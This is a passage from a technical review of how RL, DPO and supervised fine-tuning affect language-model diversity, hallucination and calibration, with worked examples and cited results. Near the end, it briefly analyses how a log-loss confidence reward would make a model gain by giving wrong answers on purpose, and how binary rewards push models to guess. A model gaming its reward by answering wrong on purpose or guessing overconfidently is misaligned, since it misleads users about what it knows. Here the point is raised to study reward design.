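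| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics average | Pass@8 to pass@64 | 55.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics average | Pass@8 to pass@64 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH500 | Pass@16 | 69.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, MATH500 | Pass@16 | 87.8% | 91.6% |

In Yao's experiments, pass@16 rose on all six mathematics benchmarks for all three model sizes. This does not contradict Yue and colleagues' findings, because a base model may overtake the RL model only at a larger k. In the Lean experiments described earlier, the reversal appeared at 256 attempts. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already had instruction training. It solved most of the database problems within 16 attempts before RL began, so there were more problems it could lose the ability to solve. Its RL-trained versions could still solve only about 85% of the problems it had solved before.

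### Entropy collapse

Several groups attribute the loss of pass@k to entropy collapse, a rapid fall in token entropy during RL. For a policy with a separate softmax score for each response, the rate of the fall has a simple form. If response y's score rises at rate g(y), the policy's entropy changes at the rate

−Cov[log π(y), g(y)],

where the covariance is over the policy's own samples. Entropy falls when the responses that are already likely are also the ones that training strengthens. In the running example, with g equal to reward minus average reward, it initially falls at a rate of 0.14. If C were the only correct answer, it would rise at the same rate. The direction of the KL does not appear in this formula except through its effect on g.

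Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, identified this covariance as the cause of collapse. They also fitted the curve R = b − a exp(H) to accuracy R and entropy H. On that curve, accuracy peaks at b − a when entropy reaches zero, so a run that uses up its entropy early also stops improving early.

The curve relating entropy to accuracy does not show that more entropy always helps. Li and colleagues cite work in which the entropy of particular tokens tracked diversity better than the entropy of whole sentences did. In an ablation by Yao and colleagues, a forward-KL penalty gave worse results than a reverse-KL penalty. They suggest that the forward-KL penalty kept entropy too high for mathematics. Li's GRPO and reverse-KL runs lost diversity late in training, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the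 Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the problem as one of training for too long.

### Changing the direction of the penalty

Li and colleagues argue that the usual reverse-KL penalty is a primary cause of the loss of diversity. Their method, DPH-RL, splits the training prompts by how often the initial model solves them. On prompts the initial model usually fails, the new model trains on reward alone. On prompts the initial model solves in at least six of eight attempts (seven for Qwen), the new model trains only on a divergence term, computed on stored correct responses from the initial model. With forward KL, training on these solved prompts is supervised training on the initial model's own filtered answers, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsing old material.

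The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on BIRD. Accuracy is measured on answers generated by always choosing the most probable token, and the mathematics column averages pass@8 to pass@64 on subjects outside the training data.

| Penalty | BIRD accuracy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
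| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| DPH, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well on the task used for training, while forward KL does far better on the other two tests. But the two runs differ in much more than the direction of the KL. The reverse-KL run applies its penalty to the model's current responses, whether right or wrong, whereas the forward-KL run, DPH, replays the initial model's correct responses to easy prompts. If the reverse-KL run used GRPO's standard k3 loss, the token-level gradient of its penalty was also that of a forward KL.

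The DPH rows make a better comparison because they use the same division of prompts and the same source of stored responses. In Li's numbering, α = 1 is forward KL and α = 0 is reverse KL, the opposite of the numbering in Kruszewski's experiments. Moving towards forward KL steadily raised pass@16 on both database tests. This is explained by the generators, which determine the pull to restore a stored response's probability. When that probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, the pull is 0.08 at α = 0.2, 0.49 at α = 0.8 and 1 under forward KL. When the response has its original probability, the pull continues under forward KL but stops at the other two settings, so some of forward KL's advantage may come from extra training on correct answers.

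Li and colleagues found that applying the forward-KL idea to more prompts raised pass@16 but lowered accuracy under greedy decoding. When they used all 8,958 prompts for both reward and replay, with the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH, pass@16 on BIRD was 76.6%, above the starting model, and greedy accuracy was 57.4%, below GRPO. When they used replay only on the 692 prompts that the initial model had solved in all eight attempts, the figures were 73.5% and 61.4%.

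Li and colleagues also measured variety directly. They built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it with RL and drew 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. If the styles were equally accurate, the reward-tilted policy would have kept their original proportions, as in the equal-reward case discussed with MARA. The reverse-KL run must then have favored one style more than its target policy would.

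Two 2026 ablations favour reverse KL. Yao and colleagues changed only the penalty towards the reference, keeping the model, prompts and source of samples the same. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and k3-type estimators, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500. Forward KL scored higher on AIME 2025, with 18.9% against 11.8%. Subtracting a baseline, a step meant only to reduce noise, lowered the reverse-KL score on MATH500 to 68.3%, below forward KL's 75.2%. This drop of 16.5 points was larger than the original 9.2-point gap between reverse and forward KL.

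The k3 variant in Yao's appendix also has a gradient problem. It weights each token by the k3 values from that token onwards, which is correct for later tokens but has the same effect for the current token as putting k3 in the reward. In the earlier example with responses A and B, putting k3 in the reward gave a gradient of −0.202, which pushed the model away from the reference. The corresponding forward-KL estimator gives −0.354. If the forward run used that estimator in the same way, forward KL may have performed worse because its penalty had the larger error.

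He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers with two penalties, one for moving away from the initial model and one for moving away from the current policy. They kept the first as a reverse KL and varied only the second. Over three random seeds, the version with a forward KL as the second penalty trained more steadily but reached a lower reward. They did not measure diversity in this comparison.

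He's forward version does not follow a forward-KL gradient either, because it adds (πₜ/π) log(πₜ/π) to the penalty inside the reward, which PPO does not differentiate. Here πₜ is the current policy and π is the policy after an update. When the two policies are close, this term is roughly the negative of the reverse version's log(π/πₜ), so to first order it rewards movement away from the current policy. DPH's forward-KL term avoids this problem because it uses fixed samples, as supervised fine-tuning does.

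### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of the loss to the people who compare responses. They argue that annotators prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and found this bias in preference data after controlling for correctness. If the learned reward is the true reward plus c log π₀(y), where c measures the bias, the reward-tilted policy becomes proportional to

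π₀(y)^(1 + c/β) exp(true reward/β).

The extra exponent makes common responses even more common. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference policy generates one twice as often as the other. The bias gives the more common answer a higher reward, though the rewards should be equal. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy generates that answer 4 times as often as the other. With β = 0.01, the ratio is 2¹¹, or 2,048.

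This explanation applies to RLHF and DPO, which both learn from comparisons, but not to training with a reward that only checks the final answer. Zhang and colleagues get more varied responses when they ask the trained model to write several, with a probability for each, than when they repeat an ordinary prompt. This suggests that the model can still produce some of the missing variety.

### Dividing the loss between the explanations

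At the supervised stage, narrow data and overfitting explain the loss of diversity, which forward KL does not predict. In RLHF and DPO, a target distribution sharpened by reward differences and typicality could account for most of the loss, provided training gets near that target. With verifiable rewards, the target accounts for less of the loss because correct answers earn the same reward, and training dynamics and the loss of rare answers from finite samples matter more. The f-DPG and DPH experiments show that the choice of divergence also affects diversity, but no study reports how much of the total loss it causes.

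Researchers could measure part of that share by splitting the entropy lost during RL:

H(π₀) − H(π) = [H(π₀) − H(πᵦ)] + [H(πᵦ) − H(π)].

The first bracket is the diversity lost in the target itself. The second is the diversity lost because the model doesn't match the target, for reasons that include the direction of the KL divergence, the path of training and the samples. Researchers could estimate the first by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Classifying the responses by style or method, as in Li's five-style test, would keep differences in wording from dominating the result.

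An experiment to separate the causes of diversity loss would start from one base model. The supervised runs would use the same number of examples but vary the number of responses per prompt (one or eight) and the number of writers (one or many). The RL runs would start from a single supervised checkpoint and vary the direction of the KL, as in the experiment proposed for DPO and RLHF. Repeating the RL runs with typicality removed from the reward would show how much of the diversity loss comes from annotators' preference for typical responses. Comparing all runs at equal accuracy, with the same chat template and at several training lengths, would avoid mistaking a run that learned less for one that preserved more diversity.

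## Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. If the direction of the KL explains how the two kinds of training differ, hallucination should come mainly from supervised fine-tuning. This explanation assumes that the demonstrations are true but that the model can't represent their distribution exactly. A model trained with forward KL then puts some probability on false text in order to cover everything the demonstrators write, as in the two-token example, whereas a model trained with reverse KL drops some of the true text.

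On factual questions, a model is often limited by not knowing which answer goes with which question. Suppose there are ten possible answers, each right for a tenth of the questions, and the model must use the same response distribution for every question. For each question, the target assigns a probability of 0.1% to each wrong answer, either 10% or 0.1% to "I don't know", and the rest to the right answer. The best forward-KL fit is the average of the targets across questions. The best reverse-KL fit is proportional to their geometric mean, which is small for any response that is improbable on most questions.

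| Target says "I don't know" | Fit | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | Forward KL | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| 10% of the time | Reverse KL | 2% | 15% | 84% |
| 0.1% of the time | Forward KL | 10% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% of the time | Reverse KL | 10% | 86% | 5% |

Reverse KL greatly reduces the number of wrong answers when the target sometimes abstains, though it also loses most of the right ones. If the target almost never abstains, no single response is acceptable for every question, and reverse KL barely helps.

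### Loss truncation

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) applied the divergence explanation to news headlines. The supervised loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a reference headline approaches zero, so Kang and Hashimoto argued that the model must learn to produce even invalid ones. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a summarisation dataset, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text, such as the day of the week. The average loss on these headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on headlines the text supported.

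Total variation would limit the influence of such examples because it never exceeds 1, but it is hard to optimise for text. Loss truncation is a substitute that trains on all the data at first and then skips the examples with the highest loss. If training drops a fraction c of the data, the squared total variation between the model and the full data is at most

½ KL(remaining data ‖ model) + 2c + c².

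In the main experiment, c was 0.6, which makes the last two terms 1.56. Since total variation can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

The method still worked in practice. Crowd workers gave its headlines an average score of 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for headlines written by people and 3.51 for those from an ordinary model with beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs. But Kang and Hashimoto took the rated headlines from the most probable tenth of the truncated model's samples, so some of the gain may come from that selection.

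This is weak evidence about KL direction, because the unsupported facts were in the data. A model that matched the data exactly would add such facts to about 35% of its headlines, whichever divergence it minimised. Loss truncation also minimises forward KL on the examples it keeps, so it changes the target rather than the direction. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) later used total variation as a training objective, with loss truncation as a baseline.

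### Training on facts the model lacks

True demonstrations may also teach a model to hallucinate. If a demonstrator states a fact that the model doesn't know, training makes the model more likely to answer confidently without the knowledge to support it. Schulman conjectured this in a 2023 talk. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions.

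The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when validation accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the model had learned every example, the unknown facts did serious harm. Across all the runs, test accuracy in per cent was roughly

36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and u is the same for unknown facts. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts, the harm reached questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

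Accuracy was lowest when the model fitted all its training examples. This is some evidence against the divergence explanation, in which forward KL leads a model to put probability on false text when it can't fit its training data closely. However, Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, and some of the lost accuracy may be due to forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

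In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a default response to unfamiliar questions. This default is the single distribution that minimises the loss over the unfamiliar training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the average of those examples' responses, as in the forward-KL rows of the ten-answer example.

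They tested this on Llama 2 7B. When the right answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data were always B or C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards half B and half C. On trivia questions, a model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Relabelling the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" made the model abstain on unfamiliar test questions instead. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random examples, abstention no longer depended on how familiar the question was. All these runs used the supervised loss, so the differences came from the labels.

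### Generating true text and recognising it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that pretraining leads to some false output even if the training data contains no errors. It relates generation to the task of classifying plausible strings as valid or invalid. Half the strings are samples from the training distribution p, which are all valid. The other half are random samples from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model π can be used as the classifier by labelling a string valid if its probability under π is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

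Let A be the set of strings that the model classifies as valid, V the set of all valid strings, and e the classifier's error rate. Then 2e equals the probability that p gives to strings outside A plus the fraction of E that lies inside A.

- Each error inside A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E inside A is at most the model's total probability on those errors.
- The probability that p gives to strings outside A is at most the model's own probability there plus δ, where δ = |π(A) − p(A)|. The valid strings outside A have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, and the rest of its probability there is on errors.

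Adding the two gives

rate of false output ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

This proof does not depend on how the model was trained. Forward KL is used only to argue that δ, a simple measure of miscalibration, should be small. If the model multiplied the probability of every string in A by s and renormalised, the slope of the supervised loss at s = 1 would be π(A) − p(A). If the model can make this adjustment, δ is therefore zero at a minimum of the supervised loss, whereas minimising reverse KL does not guarantee this.

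If a model that knows nobody's birthday guesses evenly among 365 dates, δ is zero and it is almost always wrong. If it always answers "I don't know", it is never wrong. The bound allows this error rate of zero because δ is 1 when the training data always gives a date. The reverse-KL fit that abstained 84% of the time similarly avoided errors by abstaining far more often than its target.

If a model can't abstain, changing the direction of the KL divergence can't remove the errors. For questions with one right answer among C options, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error that the model family can achieve. This bound doesn't depend on δ. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it assigns "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities as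 it would if the sentence began with "He". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", the model is wrong at least half the time under any training objective.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the lower bound on the hallucination rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. If facts that appear once make up 20% of a sample, about 20% of further draws from the same source will be facts missing from the sample. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model hallucinates such facts at a rate close to this or higher. Their proof assumes that documents are error-free and contain at most one such fact each, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. It does not imply that a model must hallucinate facts that appear many times or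 make arithmetic errors.

The 2025 version adds prompts and abstentions. It also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a calibrated model's minimum error rate is therefore about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion.

### Avoiding false text and covering true text

Unlimited data would not necessarily solve the problem. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a learner that sees random valid strings from an unknown infinite set K, which is one of a known list of candidates. The learner is consistent if it eventually produces only strings in K, and it has breadth if it can eventually produce every string in K that it hasn't seen. They prove that the learner can't have both properties if no algorithm could eventually identify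 K from valid strings alone, as is the case for most interesting lists.

For example, suppose K is either all the integers or all the integers from some negative number upwards. A learner that has seen nothing below −7 can't tell whether −8 is valid. It can safely keep to positive integers, but then it misses valid negative ones. If it tries to cover all the negative integers that might be valid, it may produce invalid ones.

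The theorem also assumes that a program can decide whether the trained generator could ever produce a given string. Models that generate one token at a time satisfy this assumption. Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list for which no generator can have both properties, even without this assumption.

Kalavasis and colleagues connect breadth with a finite forward KL and consistency with a finite reverse KL. Despite this connection, their theorem does not support the divergence explanation, because it concerns only which strings have nonzero probability. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so by these definitions it always has breadth and is never consistent, whichever KL it minimises. For practical models, the rate of false output matters more. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate, some list of candidates permits that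 rate but no lower one. It leaves open when accepting more false output would allow more breadth.

The learner in the theorem sees only valid strings. If it also saw strings labelled invalid, it could achieve both properties for any countable list. In the integer example, learning that −8 is invalid would be enough to determine where K begins. RL gives a model this kind of information whenever a false answer gets a low reward, so an RL model could hallucinate less than a supervised one for reasons unrelated to reverse KL.

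### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong grading, and they argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimise models for such tests. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

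The same choice changes the target in RL. Suppose a model uses one distribution for all its unfamiliar questions, its guesses are right 10% of the time, and the reference policy abstains half the time. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. With a reverse-KL penalty, the optimum is the reward-tilted policy, here based on each response's average reward.

| Reward for a wrong answer | β | Abstentions at the optimum |
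|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 26.9% |
| −1 | 1 | 69.0% |
| −1 | 0.1 | 99.97% |

Every row uses the same KL direction, but the model abstains less than the reference policy under one reward and more under the other.

Experimental results are consistent with this calculation. Kang and colleagues trained models using PPO, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. A guess with probability s of being right has an expected reward of 5s − 3. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining for any s above 0 if abstaining earns −3, but only for s above 60% if abstaining earns 0. The next table compares these runs with the supervised runs on trivia questions.

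| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar questions | Result on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | True answer as the label | Wrong answers |
| Supervised | "I don't know" as the label | Abstentions |
| PPO | Abstaining earns −3 | Guesses |
| PPO | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstentions |

*TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar contrast in GRPO training. With a binary reward, abstentions quickly fell to almost zero. With a three-level reward that gave 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model continued to abstain at a meaningful rate. The difference arises because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. If a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention, a binary reward gives all four the same score, so the model doesn't learn from them. The three-level reward puts the abstention 0.75 above the average. If another response in the group is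 right, the binary reward puts the abstention below average and makes it less probable. Abstentions also became rarer under the three-level reward in groups that contained a right answer, so the model was not learning to abstain on everything.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that RL made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and attributed this to rewards that don't discourage overconfident answers. Adding synthetic unanswerable math problems to the training data reduced this effect.

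On this evidence, reward design determines whether an RL model guesses or abstains. The direction of the KL may still affect how often a model is wrong, but experiments that varied it gave mixed results. Moving towards reverse KL raised the share of valid proofs in Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiments, but reverse KL gave far fewer right answers than forward KL in Zhu and colleagues' self-distillation on recent news. Neither result separates abstentions from false answers, even though reverse KL avoided most of the errors in the ten-answer example by abstaining.

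## Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The direction account predicts that RL models will be overconfident, but overconfidence would support the account only if the models were more confident than the reward-tilted policy.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

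ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.10. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

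### Three kinds of confidence

A language model's confidence in an answer can be defined in several ways. One is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This works for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, but in open questions different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability. A researcher can instead sample many responses, group them by meaning and count how often each answer appears. The model's output can also include a stated confidence, in words or as a number.

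These measures can disagree about the same model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after correcting the token probabilities. The measures can also differ when a model reasons before answering. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, that answer's tokens are nearly certain, even if another sample would have reached a different one.

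### Why maximum likelihood favours calibration

Suppose an answer is right with probability s and the model gives it probability q. The expected supervised loss is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = s. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If s is 0.7, the loss is 0.611 for a model that gives the answer 70% and 1.389 for one that gives it 99%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole responses grouped by meaning. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and renormalising would lower the model's confidence to 60% and cut the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense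 if and only if no such rescaling, chosen separately for each level of confidence, lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling in their argument about hallucination.

They assume that training finds these adjustments, which they consider plausible when the adjustments are easy to learn. To lower the probability of every wording of "Paris", the model must accurately estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. This is easy for a short factual question and hard for a problem that takes many steps to solve.

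The result also applies only to data like the training data. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a log loss to train a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question. When trained only on trivia, the model was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its Brier score on a story-completion task was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training data reduced the score to 0.108. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) also treated unfamiliar data as the harder test for the earlier models BERT and RoBERTa.

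Overfitting also breaks the link, because the loss on new questions rises as the model memorises its training answers. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident and base language models, which have only been pretrained, are not. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

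### The reward-tilted target is overconfident

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and one answer is right for 70% of them and a second answer for the other 30%. A reference policy that gives the two answers those probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but its sampled answers are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always giving the first answer would be right 70% of the time, so a reward for correctness favours putting all the probability on that answer.

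With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected rewards of the two answers are 0.7 and 0.3. At β = 0.1, the log-odds formula for the reward-tilted policy adds (0.7 − 0.3)/0.1 = 4 to the reference log-odds of 0.85. The tilted policy therefore gives the first answer 99.2% of the time, although that answer is right only 70% of the time. At β = 1 it gives the first answer 77.7% of the time, and the share stays above 70% for every finite β.

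If the model can represent this target, fitting it by forward KL would give the same 99.2%. After supervised training on samples from the target, the model's probabilities would match how often answers appear in the samples, but not how often they are correct.

Reward filtering has a similar effect. If a developer samples one response per question and keeps the correct ones, the first answer makes up 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, of the training data. A second round raises this to 92.7%. Sampling until every question has exactly one correct response would restore the 70:30 split, so the overconfidence comes from dropping the questions whose sampled response was wrong.

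The direction of the KL divergence can also affect calibration when the model is misspecified. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of question, and the correct probability of the first answer is 90% for one kind and 50% for the other. If the model must use the same distribution for both, forward KL gives the first answer 70%, which is calibrated over the group, and reverse KL gives it 75%. If the correct probabilities were 99% and 41%, forward KL would still give 70%, but reverse KL would give 89%. The direction of the KL could therefore cause overconfidence after RL in principle, but it isn't needed to explain it.

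### Early measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show which stage caused the increase.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters, and that calibration generally improved with model size. A model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated. They largely fixed this on three tests by dividing the model's log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and renormalising, but warned that more intensive RL might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

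The tilted policy behaves much the same way when the reward is for correctness. The table repeats the two-answer example with β = 0.3 and different probabilities that the first answer is right.

| Chance of being right | Probability under the tilted policy | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.5% | 60.6% |
| 70% | 89.8% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 87.5% |

A single temperature nearly undoes the tilt, though an exact correction would need a temperature of 2.6 in the top row and 2.2 in the bottom row. This is only an illustration, because the real reward came from human preferences. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token because the shift after RLHF varies. It reports calibration improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods.

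### Base, supervised and RL models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of their size or whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident when they were.

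In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and reduced the calibration error with further fine-tuning designed for that purpose.

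Neither the direction of the KL nor sampling easily explains the DPO result, since DPO fits fixed preference pairs with a forward KL. Like RLHF, though, DPO has a target that favours preferred responses over others. This evidence favours the target as the explanation, although the Mistral comparison covers only one family of models and overfitting to pairs that people compared only once may add to the effect. A stricter test would fit the same reward-tilted policy in both directions, as f-DPG can, and measure the calibration of each resulting model.

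Maximum likelihood did not guarantee calibration either. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration would fail here, because a model can't estimate its answer before it has done the reasoning. They checked this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own answers directly from the question. The models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

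Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found a lower ECE in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions, at every size and with all three of its methods of measuring confidence. The effect may depend on the measure and the post-training recipe.

Researchers also disagree about how useful a base model is for correcting the confidence of its post-trained version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used base models to make this correction without labelled answers. On medical multiple-choice questions, this cut ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But a base model that is calibrated on its own short answers may not be calibrated on another model's long reasoning. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient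 Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the probabilities that Qwen3 base models gave to the post-trained models' outputs were a worse guide than agreement among the post-trained models' own samples.

### When supervised fine-tuning harms calibration

A supervised model learns how often its demonstrators give an answer, which equals the probability that the answer is right only if the demonstrators are right. Small datasets and repeated passes add the risk of overfitting. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well several confidence scores separated good outputs from bad ones during supervised fine-tuning. This measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it rose from 0.064 before training to 0.345 afterward for average token probability, but fell from 0.094 to −0.238 for another score. These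 figures measure ranking rather than calibration in the strict sense, since halving every confidence would change the ECE but not the ranking.

Overfitting may also explain part of the miscalibration that people attribute to RLHF. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. The paper suggests that post-training may have overfitted the chat model. A model can be very certain of its answer to each paraphrase and still answer them differently, which would not be expected from a sharper target distribution alone.

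### Rewarding accurate confidence

Stated confidence depends directly on how the reward model scores expressions of certainty and doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports scores from an OpenAssistant reward model of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers expressing certainty and −1.86 for those expressing doubt. At β = 1, the gap between plain and doubtful answers would multiply the odds in favour of the plain ones by about 360.

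The reverse is also possible. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, averaging over c gives an expected reward of

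p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p², and p² is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the two-answer example, giving the first answer earns 0.49 with 70% confidence and 0.41 with 99% confidence, and giving the second answer with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

Some proper scoring rules would encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose. If log loss replaces the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

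They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so uncertainty was often warranted. The table shows results for stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other tasks. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the plain RL model's answers are right.

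| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain RL with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

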